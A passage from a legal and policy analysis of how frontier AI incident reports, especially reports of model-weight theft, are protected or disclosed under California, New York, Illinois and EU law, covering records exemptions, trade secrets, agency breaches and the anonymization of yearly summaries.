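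Agencies can apply that kind of exemption broadly. CalMatters' *Data from 911 calls at ICE detention centers must be released* (2026) describes a request to the San Diego County sheriff for records of alleged sexual assaults at a private detention center. A spokesperson said the sheriff's office was not investigating those cases but couldn't release more records because they were part of "a law enforcement investigation". State lawmakers responded with a bill to make the 911 records public unless release would substantially interfere with an active investigation. That bill would not cover incident reports about AI models, and someone requesting Cal OES's emails might face a similar refusal.

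New York's exemption may not protect the additional information that DIGIT can require after an incident under section 1429, because it covers reports submitted under section 1422. This information would probably be more detailed than the first report. DIGIT can't fix the gap by regulation alone, because the records law recognizes exemptions made by "state or federal statute". It could ask developers to file the extra details as amended reports under section 1422, which the exemption covers.

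In the EU, the Commission's emails and briefings are documents under Regulation 1049/2001, and so is the provider's report. The same exceptions apply to all of them, along with one for internal deliberations. Whether a document can be withheld depends much more on whether its release would cause harm than on who wrote it.

### Below-threshold reports

A developer that voluntarily reports the silent theft of its model has the weakest express protection. A theft that has hurt nobody is not a critical safety incident, so a letter about it is not obviously "a report of a critical safety incident", even if the developer sends it through Cal OES's portal. In California and New York, it is also harder to argue that the letter was submitted "pursuant to this section", because neither law invites voluntary reports of this kind.

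The developer could argue that the exemption should depend on what it reported, not on what later turned out to be true. If the exemption depended on what turned out to be true, Cal OES would have to investigate every incident before it knew whether the report was confidential. The argument is persuasive if the developer filed early because it believed someone might have died because of the theft. It is much weaker if the developer said in its own letter that no one was injured.

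In California, a report of the same theft could be better protected from disclosure if it came from an employee. SB 53 exempts whistleblower reports from public records requests if they come from staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, even if the reports don't describe such an incident. These employees can tell the Attorney General that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. If poor security let a foreign government copy a dangerous model, the employee's account might be exempt while the company's letter to Cal OES was not.

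Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page offers a portal where developers and the public can "confidentially submit" reports. That assurance offers little protection if the exemption doesn't apply, because California courts have held that an agency can't make a public record private just by promising confidentiality.

A developer would have to rely on other exemptions. The Public Records Act has one for critical infrastructure information that someone voluntarily submits to Cal OES, and it also protects the sender's identity. This exemption would suit a voluntary report well if the developer could show that its systems count as critical infrastructure. Data centers plausibly do, but it would be harder to show that model weights do. The exemption for investigations may also apply.

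AB 979 could protect technical details more dependably. It requires the state's cyber center to develop the California AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a guide for sharing information about threats to AI systems. Information about attackers' methods shared under the Playbook is confidential, with some exceptions, whether or not anyone was hurt. An earlier version of the bill allowed access only to approved state employees and contractors, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A developer could send its technical evidence through the Playbook and keep its covering letter short.

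Emergency notices can also fall outside the express exemptions, even when the incident qualifies. If a developer sent its 24-hour warning to a local police department and not to Cal OES, DIGIT or either Illinois office, the exemptions in the AI laws would not cover the police department's copy. The police could probably still withhold it as part of an investigation.

The EU avoids most of these problems because its exceptions to public access depend on the harm that release would cause. A theft report filed under the voluntary Code of Practice could reveal as much about a provider's defenses as one the AI Act required, and the Commission could refuse access to either.

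### Copies sent to a legislature

If Cal OES sends a report to the California Legislature, the Legislative Open Records Act governs that copy instead of the Public Records Act. SB 53 exempts incident reports only from the Public Records Act, so a requester could argue that the exemption doesn't cover the Legislature's copy.

This argument would probably fail. The Legislative Open Records Act doesn't require the release of records that another state law exempts, and it protects much of the correspondence sent to individual members. The larger risk to confidentiality is that a member will choose to disclose a report. SB 53 doesn't forbid a legislator from describing one at a public hearing, and a legislator who thinks Cal OES has ignored a serious theft would have a good reason to do so.

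New York's legislature also has separate records rules, but they are in section 88 of Article 6, the article the RAISE Act names, so the exemption covers a copy that DIGIT sends to lawmakers. A bill in the New York State Senate (2022) proposed to repeal section 88 and extend more of the records law to the legislature. The Illinois Freedom of Information Act applies to the General Assembly, so its exemption should also cover a copy sent there.

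### Copies sent to a federal agency

New York's law extends its Article 6 exemption to any copy that DIGIT sends to another government body, such as the state police. Article 6 doesn't govern federal records, however, so a copy that reaches the FBI or another federal agency comes under the federal Freedom of Information Act.

New York couldn't fix this with broader wording. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, and Congress decided which federal records the public may see. The federal act lets agencies withhold records that another federal statute protects. The FBI may take New York's wishes into account, but it needs a federal exemption to refuse the request.

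Several federal exemptions could apply:

- Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national defense or foreign policy. A developer's report isn't classified just because it mentions foreign spies. The agency's own analysis of who carried out the theft is more likely to be.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that is confidential and came from outside the federal government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information can be confidential if its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government with an assurance of privacy. The Court didn't decide whether that assurance is always necessary.
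- Exemption 7 covers law-enforcement records whose release could cause certain harms, such as interfering with a case or exposing a confidential source. A state agency can count as a confidential source.

The exemption for commercial information might not cover everything in an incident report. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington held, in a case about the suppliers of an execution drug, that the information itself must be commercial, and that it isn't enough for its release to hurt a company's business. A description of a developer's systems or products might qualify, but a sentence saying that the theft injured three people might not.

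Whether the public can obtain a report therefore depends partly on which agency receives it. The FBI would probably add the report to an investigation and could withhold it under Exemption 7 for as long as release might do harm. A federal agency that only studies AI models would find it harder to show that it had compiled the report for law enforcement, and might have to rely on the narrower commercial exemption. Since 2016, agencies have generally also had to foresee harm from a release before withholding anything, so a report may become easier to obtain as it ages.

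Congress, unlike New York, can write a rule that covers both federal and state records laws. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a federal law, encourages companies to share technical data about cyberattacks. According to the findings in *California AB 979*, data shared with a state or local government under the act is exempt from that government's records laws. The findings in an early draft of the bill also cite the federal Freedom of Information Act and a ban on using the data in regulatory enforcement.

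The federal act's definition of threat data includes a description of what an intruder took, so the act could cover part of a report on a breach of model weights. But Congress set the act to expire in September 2025 and has since extended it for short periods. A developer would need to check that the act was still in force before relying on it.

### Subpoenas and lawsuits

A records exemption limits what a member of the public can demand, but it doesn't stop a court from ordering someone to produce the report as evidence. California's Public Records Act expressly preserves litigants' rights to obtain evidence from each other.

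If thieves use a stolen model to attack a hospital and a patient dies, the patient's family might sue the developer for negligence. They could ask the developer for its own copy of the report, along with access logs and internal emails that the state never received. The exemption for Cal OES's copy wouldn't give the developer grounds to refuse. The New York and Illinois AI acts expressly create no private right to sue over violations, but neither abolishes lawsuits under existing law.

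The family could also subpoena Cal OES. California lets a public body resist the subpoena if it received the information in confidence, and a judge then weighs the need for secrecy against the need for the evidence. Even if the family won, the judge could limit who sees the report and forbid the family from publishing it.

The public might learn more from an enforcement case. If a state attorney general sued a developer for reporting late, the report would be central evidence, and court files are normally open unless a judge seals them. But the developer might settle before anyone filed the report in court.

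### The argument over public access

The best argument for public access is that outsiders otherwise can't tell whether the receiving office did its job. If Cal OES left a report unshared for months, and the report and the emails about it stayed secret, voters might never learn that officials had failed to act on a warning. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the state report that influenced SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effectiveness depends heavily on the agencies enforcing it and their resources. The public needs some evidence from the files to judge the agencies or their resources.

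The California Legislature supported this view in SB 53's findings, writing that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", and that mandatory reporting is needed to inform both the government and the public. Companies haven't reliably reported incidents voluntarily. Bommasani's group found that only three of the 13 AI companies it studied did so regularly. In September 2026, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, credited one recent disclosure of an AI security incident to OpenAI and another to reporting by Reuters, not to a report released by a state.

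The main argument against disclosure is that it helps attackers. A report may reveal how an intruder got in while the developer or its competitors still have the same weakness. It may also show the intruder what investigators have noticed, or confirm that a stolen file is genuine. Because people can usually request records without giving a reason, a foreign intelligence service could use a front company to ask for the report on its own operation. To address this risk, Congress barred US intelligence agencies from answering records requests from foreign governments and their representatives. The three state AI laws contain no similar rule, so preventing such disclosures depends on their exemptions.

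Developers might also write less in their reports if they expected the public to read them. They are largely free to do so, because the states require only a short statement. Reviewing each report line by line would also take staff time, and some California agencies say they are overwhelmed. WTOP News' *Fees for public records?* (2026) reports that records requests to one city, Downey, had risen 73% since 2019. But frontier AI incidents that cause death or injury should be rare, so redacting these reports would take little work.

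The danger from disclosure doesn't justify keeping entire reports secret forever. An intruder's methods are sensitive while others can still copy them. The dates on which Cal OES received a report and told the federal government would usually be safe to release once the investigation had ended. SB 53 already takes a more selective approach to the safety documents that developers publish. Developers may remove sensitive passages, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. The Legislature could have applied the same approach to incident reports, delaying release long enough for developers to fix the weakness.

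## How are trade secrets and security details protected in government hands?

Even when the public can't obtain an incident report, officials can lose, leak or choose to publish it. The three state laws do little to prevent this. Their only rule limiting which staff may read a report seems to apply to a different kind of document, and none of the three laws requires an office to delete old reports. EU law imposes stricter duties. Under all four laws, a developer has a better chance of stopping a planned release than of winning compensation after a leak.

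### What a report gives away

Some of the sensitive information in an incident report is commercial. A competitor would pay to know a model's architecture (how its layers fit together) or the company's training methods, and would pay far more for the weights. Other information is sensitive mainly for security reasons: the flaw the intruder used, the defenses that failed, and what the developer knows about the intruder. Commercial secrets can stay valuable for years, while a description of a flaw becomes less dangerous once everyone has fixed it.

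A developer can complete the four items on the state forms while revealing very little about its trade secrets or security. It could write that someone copied its model's weights on a certain date, and that an attack using the copy killed a hospital patient. A competitor would learn almost nothing from that, and another intruder would learn only that the theft had succeeded. The most revealing item may be the answer on internal use, which could alert a competitor to an unannounced model.

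A follow-up inquiry into the intruder's route and the data taken would reveal much more. The answers would be mostly security details, but they could accidentally give away commercial secrets. If the developer says the intruder copied four terabytes of weights, and the model stores each parameter in two bytes, a competitor can work out that the model has about two trillion parameters. A full copy of a compromised server might also include the training code.

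The developer has no express right to redact these details from a report. The redaction rule that the Illinois General Assembly passed covers documents that developers publish, and California's is similar. A developer can keep its short statement vague, but the EU's longer template makes that harder.

### What counts as a trade secret

Under California law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken steps to keep secret. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), federal law similarly requires that the information have economic value because it isn't generally known and that its owner have taken reasonable measures to protect it. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive also requires secrecy, commercial value that comes from the secrecy, and reasonable steps to protect it.

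Under each of these tests, information can remain a trade secret when more than one person knows it. Companies often share trade secrets with employees and suppliers, usually under agreements not to disclose them. A confidential report to a government is similar because a few more people learn the secret but competitors still don't. The EU directive also leaves in place laws that require companies to give trade secrets to public authorities. Publishing the information is different because it would no longer be secret.

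If a developer sends a report without any assurance of confidentiality, an opponent could later argue that it failed to take reasonable steps to keep its trade secrets confidential. A sensible precaution is to mark the trade secrets in the report and ask the office to confirm in writing that it will protect them. Even if the office refuses, the request would be evidence that the developer tried.

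The theft of a model's weights doesn't by itself end their trade secret protection, at least while the thief keeps the copy private. But if the developer's incident report admits, for example, that the company kept the weights in a storage folder without a password, a competitor could cite the admission to argue that the weights were never a trade secret. This gives developers another reason to write as little as possible about the defenses that failed.

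Trade-secret law doesn't protect every security detail in an incident report. A flaw in remote-access software that thousands of companies use isn't the developer's secret, and at least one attacker already knows about it. The design of the developer's own defenses might qualify as a trade secret, but the name of a suspected intruder probably wouldn't. The state laws address this gap by listing risks to a developer's cybersecurity separately from risks to its trade secrets among those that officials should or may consider.

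### What a state can compel

The leading case on compelled disclosure is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to win approval for its pesticides. It sued over a law that let the agency disclose some of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

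Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on what the law promised when the company submitted the data:

- Before 22 October 1972, the pesticide law made no promise of confidentiality, so later disclosure was not a taking. A criminal law already punished officials who disclosed trade secrets without authority, but the Court did not treat that as a promise to Monsanto.
- From then until 30 September 1978, applicants could mark data as trade secrets and the agency could not disclose it. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
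- After that date, the law told applicants in advance how the agency could use and disclose their data. Monsanto could decide whether to apply on those terms, so this was not a taking.

Even for the middle period, the Court refused to block the law, because Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards.

A developer that files a mandatory report in California has a weaker promise of confidentiality than Monsanto had in the middle period. SB 53 exempts the report from public-records requests but also gives the developer notice that Cal OES may send it to other offices. The firmest promise in that section of the law, as Counsel Stack reprints it, covers the annual summaries, which must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. If California repealed the exemption in 2030 and published reports from 2026, the developers would have a reasonable claim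 for compensation, but their claim would be much weaker for reports they filed after the repeal.

A developer that volunteers a below-threshold report looks more like Monsanto before 1972, because the AI laws promise it nothing about that report.

### Recent challenges to disclosure laws

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tested these limits in a suit against a different California law, AB 2013. That law requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data covering at least 12 topics. It has no exception for trade secrets, as Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out. In its request to suspend the law, xAI argued that enforcing it against the company would violate the Takings Clause. This is a stronger complaint than a developer could make about a confidential incident report, since AB 2013 requires publication.

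On 4 March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes his view that, "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets". But xAI had argued in general terms. According to PPC Land, xAI's complaint acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets and never alleged that its own were unique. The judge therefore found that xAI was unlikely to win on the complaint as written. His decision leaves open whether a state may force a company to publish a trade secret that the company can identify.

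Before the ruling, Hattingh expected SB 53 and the RAISE Act to be safer from such challenges because they concern major loss of life and billion-dollar damage, which makes the public interest stronger, and because they exempt trade secrets. The exemption fits incident reports less well, since the right to redact covers published documents. A better argument for incident reporting is Hattingh's observation that telling regulators might serve some of the public interest without public disclosure.

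xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. At a hearing on 18 November 2026 the judges appeared skeptical of its case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

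In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit considered an Oregon law that requires drug makers to report on certain price increases. The law lets a state agency publish even their trade secrets if the agency decides that the public interest requires it. The court rejected a takings claim against the law as a whole, brought before Oregon had published any trade secrets. A company might still have a takings claim if the state published its trade secrets.

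PhRMA (2026), the drug makers' trade group, has asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling and decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries "categorically lack" reasonable expectations in their trade secrets, according to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day*. In June 2026 the Court asked the federal government for its views, Scherer (2026) reported in *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*. The answer matters for AI companies because legislatures are only now starting to regulate them, and if heavy regulation defeats a takings claim, each new state reporting law makes the next claim harder to win.

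xAI also argued that AB 2013 unconstitutionally compels speech. Developers would probably struggle to make that argument against incident reporting. In the drug-price case, the Ninth Circuit distinguished factual reports from laws that make companies take positions on contested political questions, such as what counts as hate speech. The date of a break-in is a fact. But the court treated Oregon's reports as commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection, partly because they inform buyers, and a confidential incident report doesn't do that. It left open how strictly judges should review other reports to governments, while suggesting that factual ones shouldn't automatically face the strictest test.

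### Who inside the office may read a report

California requires Cal OES to give only staff with "a specific need to know the information" access to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models". The rule directly follows the paragraph about developers' summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. On the most natural reading, it covers those summaries but not a report that an outsider broke in and copied the weights.

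A developer could argue for a broader reading because the rule refers to "any reports", not just summaries, and the incident form includes whether the incident was associated with internal use. If intruders steal an unreleased model that the company's own engineers were using, the report plausibly relates to internal use. Illinois's wording gives this argument a little more support because its rule binds both the emergency agency and the Attorney General. Both receive incident reports, but only the agency receives developers' internal-use summaries.

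Even on the broader reading, the rule probably wouldn't cover a break-in that exposed only a publicly available model. This makes little sense, because the account of how the intruder got in could be just as dangerous. General state rules on information security still apply to Cal OES, and it can choose to apply the rule's limits to every incident report, but a developer can't rely on SB 53 to require that.

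New York's version is weaker. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires only "reasonable" precautions, while California and Illinois require "all necessary" ones. It also limits access to "personnel authorized to know", but an office could authorize all its staff, including those who don't need the information.

The table compares these rules with Article 78 of the EU's AI Act.

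| | California | Illinois | New York | EU, Article 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents covered | Reports related to internal use | Reports related to internal use | Reports related to internal use | All information obtained under the Act |
| Staff who may read them | Those with a specific need to know | Those with a specific need to know | Those authorized to know | No express limit |
| Standard of protection | All necessary precautions | All necessary precautions | All reasonable precautions | Adequate and effective cybersecurity |
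| Duty to collect only necessary data | None | None | None | Yes |
| Duty to delete | None | None | None | When no longer needed |
| Duty to tell the developer about a leak | None | None | None | None |

Article 78(1) protects trade secrets, expressly including source code. It also protects investigations and public and national security, which should cover security details that don't qualify as trade secrets. Article 78(2) requires authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary", to secure it and to delete it once they no longer need it. The EU's founding treaties also bind EU officials to professional secrecy, even after they leave their jobs.

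"Adequate" cybersecurity is still a vague standard, and the AI Office will have a lot to protect. Companies that signed the Code of Practice must give it unredacted copies of their safety and security frameworks within five business days of finalizing them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Anyone who broke into its files might find both a company's plans for managing risk and reports of where its defenses had failed.

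### When intruders target the receiving office

The closest precedent is a break-in at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US networks. CISA ran the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system where companies had to report to the government how they protected dangerous chemicals. In January 2024 an intruder got in through a remote-access device made by Ivanti, installed a hidden control program and returned to it several times over two days.

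CISA told the companies that the intruder might have reached their vulnerability assessments and site security plans, along with personal details of people the government had screened for links to terrorism. CISA had encrypted the data and found no evidence that the intruder had copied any of it, but it couldn't rule out access. It still held the files six months after the law behind the program expired in July 2023. A duty to delete unneeded data, like the EU's, might have reduced the amount of data exposed to the intruder.

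In other cases, attackers have clearly obtained the data they wanted. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, and American officials blamed China.

A store of four-item AI reports would contain much less than the chemical system did. But a nation-state attacker would still want to know which of its operations the developers had noticed. It might also learn something from the absence of a report, although under the state laws that could just mean that nobody had been hurt. The risk grows if an office collects logs and server copies during follow-up inquiries.

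Illinois has a good way to limit this risk. Large developers there may require outside auditors to review material on company premises and may forbid them to copy it, but they cannot impose these limits on state officials. An office could still choose to work this way, reading the most sensitive logs at the company and keeping only its conclusions. But it would then depend on the company to preserve the evidence, and it would have less to pass to federal investigators.

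If someone stole reports from Cal OES, SB 53 would not require the agency to tell the developers. California's breach-notification law for state agencies wouldn't require it either, because that law covers leaks of residents' personal information, and a description of a company's network isn't personal information.

### What a developer can do about a leak

A developer has the most options if it learns of a planned release in time. In California, it might be able to sue under trade-secret law to stop Cal OES from publishing at least the commercial parts of a report. When a business files records with a New York state agency, it can ask the agency to treat them as trade secrets. The agency must then warn the business before releasing them and give it a chance to object and go to court.

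A 1987 executive order generally requires federal agencies to give similar notice, and in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) the Supreme Court let companies ask a judge to review a planned release. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *AKZO Chemie v. Commission* (1986) that the Commission must give a company the chance to go to court before giving an outside party documents that the company claims contain business secrets. These rights are much less useful when an office forwards a report to another government body, because the state AI laws don't require the office to warn the developer.

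A developer has few legal remedies after a leak. The Illinois and New York AI acts create no private right to sue, so a developer couldn't use either one to claim damages from an office that let the wrong staff read a report. Remedies under other laws survive, as the insurance publisher IRMI notes of New York's act, but they are limited too. States are generally immune from damages suits in federal courts, and the federal trade-secret law doesn't apply to lawful government activity.

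State courts offer a little more recourse. California generally allows damages claims against public bodies only where a statute provides for them, and the claimant usually has to notify the state within six months or a year. In Illinois, a special Court of Claims hears most cases against the state and caps most injury and negligence awards at $2 million, far less than a frontier model could be worth. A takings claim has no such cap, but it normally requires a deliberate government act or one with foreseeable results, so a hacker's theft of the files would rarely qualify.

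A person who leaks a report can sometimes be prosecuted. A federal employee who discloses trade secrets without authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. California makes it a crime for officials to disclose confidential information for money, but that law wouldn't cover an official who gave a report to a journalist for free.

The EU must compensate companies for damage that its institutions cause, but only if the breach of duty is sufficiently serious and the company can prove its loss. In 2011 the EU's General Court awarded an Italian manufacturer, Idromacchine, €20,000 after the Commission breached professional secrecy by publishing damaging claims about the company's work.

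A developer may do better by suing a competitor that knowingly uses the leaked secret, since a court can order the competitor to stop. Such an order helps when the secret is a training method or an architecture, but it won't stop an attacker who has read how the last intruder got in. The developer therefore has to change its defenses as soon as it learns that security details have leaked.

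## What do the published summaries reveal?

Outsiders probably can't get the incident reports themselves, so they will have to rely on what the receiving offices choose to write about them. California, New York and Illinois each require a yearly aggregate report that summarizes critical safety incidents without naming the developers. These summaries will probably reveal little about weight breaches, because developers have to report very few such breaches and an office can't describe a single one in much detail without hinting at which developer was involved.

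### What each state must produce

The table compares the duties in the California section that Counsel Stack reprints, the amended act in the New York State Senate bill, and the act that the Illinois General Assembly passed.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Who writes it | Cal OES | DIGIT | The emergency agency, consulting the Attorney General |
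| Who receives it | Legislature and Governor | Governor, both parties' leaders in each house, and senior members of two technology committees | General Assembly and Governor |
| Incidents covered | Those Cal OES has reviewed since the last report | Those DIGIT has reviewed since the last report | Those the agency or the Attorney General has reviewed since the last report |
| Recommended changes to the act | Not required | Required, if any | Required, if any |
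| Other information on model safety | Not required | Whatever DIGIT considers relevant | Whatever the agency considers relevant |
| Express duty to publish | None | None | None |

All three laws forbid the office to include information in the published summaries that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or US national security, or that another law prohibits. These limits are stricter than the rules for forwarding a full report to another agency.

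No state expressly requires publication, but the public should still be able to read the summaries. The records exemptions cover the individual incident reports, not the yearly summary, so anyone could request a copy. A request may not be necessary in California, because Cal OES lists its past reports by year on its *Reports to the Legislature* web page, and the legislature keeps its own public record of what it receives. For example, the California State Assembly's *State and Local Agency Reports* (2026) lists a Cal OES report on a grant program and the committee that received it.

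California's first aggregate report does not appear to be out yet. Its entry in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives a due date of 1 January 2027. In August 2026 the entry had no filing date, and Cal OES's page listed nothing on frontier AI. Because there is no earlier report, the first one should cover everything Cal OES has reviewed since the law took effect at the start of 2026.

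The counts will depend on when officials review an incident, not on when it happened. If a developer files in late December and Cal OES reviews the report in January, the incident could go into the following year's summary. Readers also can't add up the three states' counts, because a deadly breach of a model sold nationwide could appear in all three summaries, possibly in different years. Without names or case numbers, nobody outside government could tell that it was the same breach.

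The extra items in New York and Illinois could be more useful than the counts. If a developer voluntarily told DIGIT about a theft that had hurt nobody, it would not count as a critical safety incident, but DIGIT could still mention it as information relevant to model safety. DIGIT could also recommend that lawmakers drop the injury condition, citing the thefts it had heard about. Cal OES is free to write to the Legislature about the same problem, but its aggregate report doesn't have to cover it.

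California's SB 53 requires two other yearly reports. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not of a critical safety incident. The Attorney General must produce an anonymized summary of whistleblower reports from AI company employees. If an employee reported a silent theft as a catastrophic danger, the Attorney General's summary might therefore include it, even though Cal OES's summary would leave it out.

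Neither Article 55 nor Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the AI Office to publish a summary of serious incidents, and the Office does not appear to have published one. The Commission must periodically evaluate the Act as a whole, but it could do that without counting incidents.

### Why leaving out the name may not hide the developer

California's summary may clarify how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, but CalMatters (2025) points out that readers won't learn which models were involved. They may still be able to guess which company a summary describes, because very few companies train frontier models, and New York and Illinois must each publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements.

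Suppose a summary reports one weight breach, and six developers are equally likely to be the victim, so each starts at about 17%. One of them, developer A, publicly paused some of its work for security reasons that year. The other five did not. Assume that a developer pauses publicly with probability 0.6 if it has had a breach and 0.1 if it hasn't. (I have invented these numbers, and nobody has measured the real ones.)

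The reader can work out how likely the public record would be under each possibility:

- If A was the victim, A paused after a breach (0.6) and five unbreached developers did not pause (0.9 each). The probability of this record is 0.6 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.354.
- If developer B was the victim, A paused for some other reason (0.1), B kept working despite its breach (0.4), and the other four did not pause (0.9 each). The probability is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.026. It is the same for each of the other four.

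The probability that A was the victim is therefore 0.354 / (0.354 + 5 × 0.026), or about 73%. Each of the others falls to about 5%.

Part of this increase comes from the other five companies' silence. A reader who knew about A's pause but had no information on the rest would estimate only 55% for A. A competitor can make a better estimate than the public because it knows whether it was breached itself. If developer B knows it was not breached, its estimate for A rises to 77%.

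The result also depends heavily on how often developers pause for reasons other than a breach. If an unbreached developer had a 0.3 chance of pausing in a given year, the estimate for A would be only 41%. In practice, a reader would have more than one clue. They might learn from the summary that the breach involved a model in internal use, and only two of the six developers might have been known to have one.

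The death or injury that makes a weight breach reportable is also a clue to which model was stolen, because a death caused by a stolen model would probably make the news. If reporters had already named the model, the summary would only confirm their story.

Leaving out the name mainly protects the developer from customers, investors and other attackers looking for a company with weak defenses, because the intruder already knows whose weights it took. A wrong guess about who was breached can also do harm. In the example, there is a 27% chance that A was not breached, and A would have trouble proving that because the office isn't supposed to reveal who was.

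### Ways to hide the developer, and their costs

The state laws don't define "anonymized" or "aggregated", and they set no minimum number of incidents per category. An office that had reviewed one weight breach could publish a count of "1" and comply on a literal reading, although that incident wouldn't have been combined with any others.

Statisticians often deal with this by suppressing small counts. The US agency that runs Medicare, for example, does not release patient counts from 1 to 10. If Cal OES withheld every number from 1 to 4, a reader would see "fewer than five" and could not tell one breach from four. The office would also have to hide any total that let readers recover the number by subtraction. If it printed a total of nine incidents, including eight cases of deception by a model, readers could work out that there was one other incident.

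Suppression works badly when almost every number is small. Critical safety incidents should be rare, so the rule might blank out the entire table every year. The office would also have to decide whether to print zeros. If it does, readers can infer from "fewer than five" that at least one incident occurred, but if it hides zeros too, they can't tell whether anything happened.

Broader categories would let the office publish a number more often. It could, for example, report three critical safety incidents without separating weight breaches from loss of control and deception. But a legislator who saw only the combined figure wouldn't know whether to fund better security around the weights in response to theft by outsiders, or better monitoring and training in response to deception by a model.

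An office could also wait before describing an incident, which would give the developer time to fix the weakness and investigators time to work. Waiting would do less to keep the developer anonymous, because news reports of developer A's pause would still be online two years later, and more details might have come out by then. In the meantime, other developers would have no warning about the intruder's methods unless someone told them privately.

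Totals covering several years make the clues less useful because the reader doesn't know which year to look at. If the six developers had one breach among them in three years, and only A paused in that time, the same assumptions would put the probability that the breach was A's at about 53% instead of 73%. A second pause would be quite likely over three years. If it was by another developer, the probability would be about 37% for each of the two.

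With multi-year totals, readers can't see whether incidents are becoming more common, at a time when a model from three years ago may be long out of date. Overlapping totals can also reveal the count for a single year. If an office published a total for 2026 to 2028 and then another for 2027 to 2029, a reader who knew the count for 2026 could calculate the one for 2029.

The laws require a new summary every year, so state offices can't switch to a three-year report. They could publish a brief summary each year and put the detailed breakdown in a longer report every third year. New York and Illinois could justify this more easily than California, since their offices can include other information they consider relevant. Illinois may also cover two years in its first summary, because its reporting duty starts in January 2027 and the summary isn't due until January 2029.

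### How ENISA does it with larger numbers

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) has collected reports of telecom failures since 2012. Operators notify their national authority of significant incidents, and the authorities send summaries to ENISA, which publishes combined figures. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) lists 188 incidents in 2024, up from 156 the year before, and 1,930 over 13 years.

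The published summaries sort the 2024 incidents by root cause: 113 system failures, 35 human errors, 25 natural events and 15 malicious acts. They also break down the technical causes, the services and equipment affected, and the number of users who lost service multiplied by the hours they lost it. ENISA's public online tool offers similar data but hides the country and the operator.

ENISA doesn't suppress small numbers. The 2024 edition includes categories with a single incident, such as one near miss. ENISA can do this because the incidents came from 28 countries with many operators, so a reader can't easily tell which operator was involved.

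In the earlier example, the victim would be harder to identify if there were more companies. With 100 companies instead of six, about ten would pause publicly even though nothing had happened to them. If 11 had paused in the year of the breach, each would have less than a 6% chance of being the victim. There are too few frontier developers for a state to get this protection, however carefully it writes its summary.

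A very large incident can still be identifiable in a summary of a large sample. Naydenov and colleagues attribute 318 million lost user hours to just eight incidents involving floods. A reader who remembers the year's worst floods could probably guess where some of those incidents happened.

A newer EU law, the NIS2 Directive, extends this kind of reporting to many other sectors. The directive, as reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, requires each member state's contact point to send ENISA an anonymized summary every three months. The summary covers significant incidents, lesser incidents, threats and near misses, including those that organizations reported voluntarily. Every six months, ENISA must share its findings with two official groups, one for policy cooperation and one for national incident response teams. ENISA doesn't have to share these findings with the public, but it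 publishes combined incident data through its online system.

The US states could copy the idea of counting near misses and voluntary reports, which would give readers more data than a handful of deadly incidents. More reports don't guarantee good statistics, though. Lendl (2026), writing for Austria's computer emergency response team, argues that ENISA's combined figures are not yet "fit for decision making", because member states may be applying the reporting rules differently. He suggests comparing countries on measures such as reports per person and the share of incidents classed as significant, and investigating any large unexplained gaps. Naydenov and colleagues give a similar warning about trends, because most countries have lowered their reporting thresholds in recent years.

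Readers also can't correct a summary's mistakes without the individual reports. The telecom report gives the number of incidents caused by third parties in 2023 as 52 in one place and 38 in another, so the rise to 65 in 2024 was either 25% or about 70%. A state AI summary would probably cover so few incidents that miscounting by one could double the total.

### What a count of zero would mean

California's first aggregate report may well list no critical safety incidents. An empty list would show only that Cal OES had not reviewed any event it counted as one. It would be decent evidence that developers had not reported a death or injury from a weight breach, but very weak evidence that nobody had stolen a model's weights.

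The injury condition keeps most thefts out of the count. The count could also miss intrusions that a developer doesn't notice or illegally doesn't report, and correct tips from the public that Cal OES doesn't read. If California later accepts a federal substitute, its count could fall to zero simply because developers are reporting to the federal government instead.

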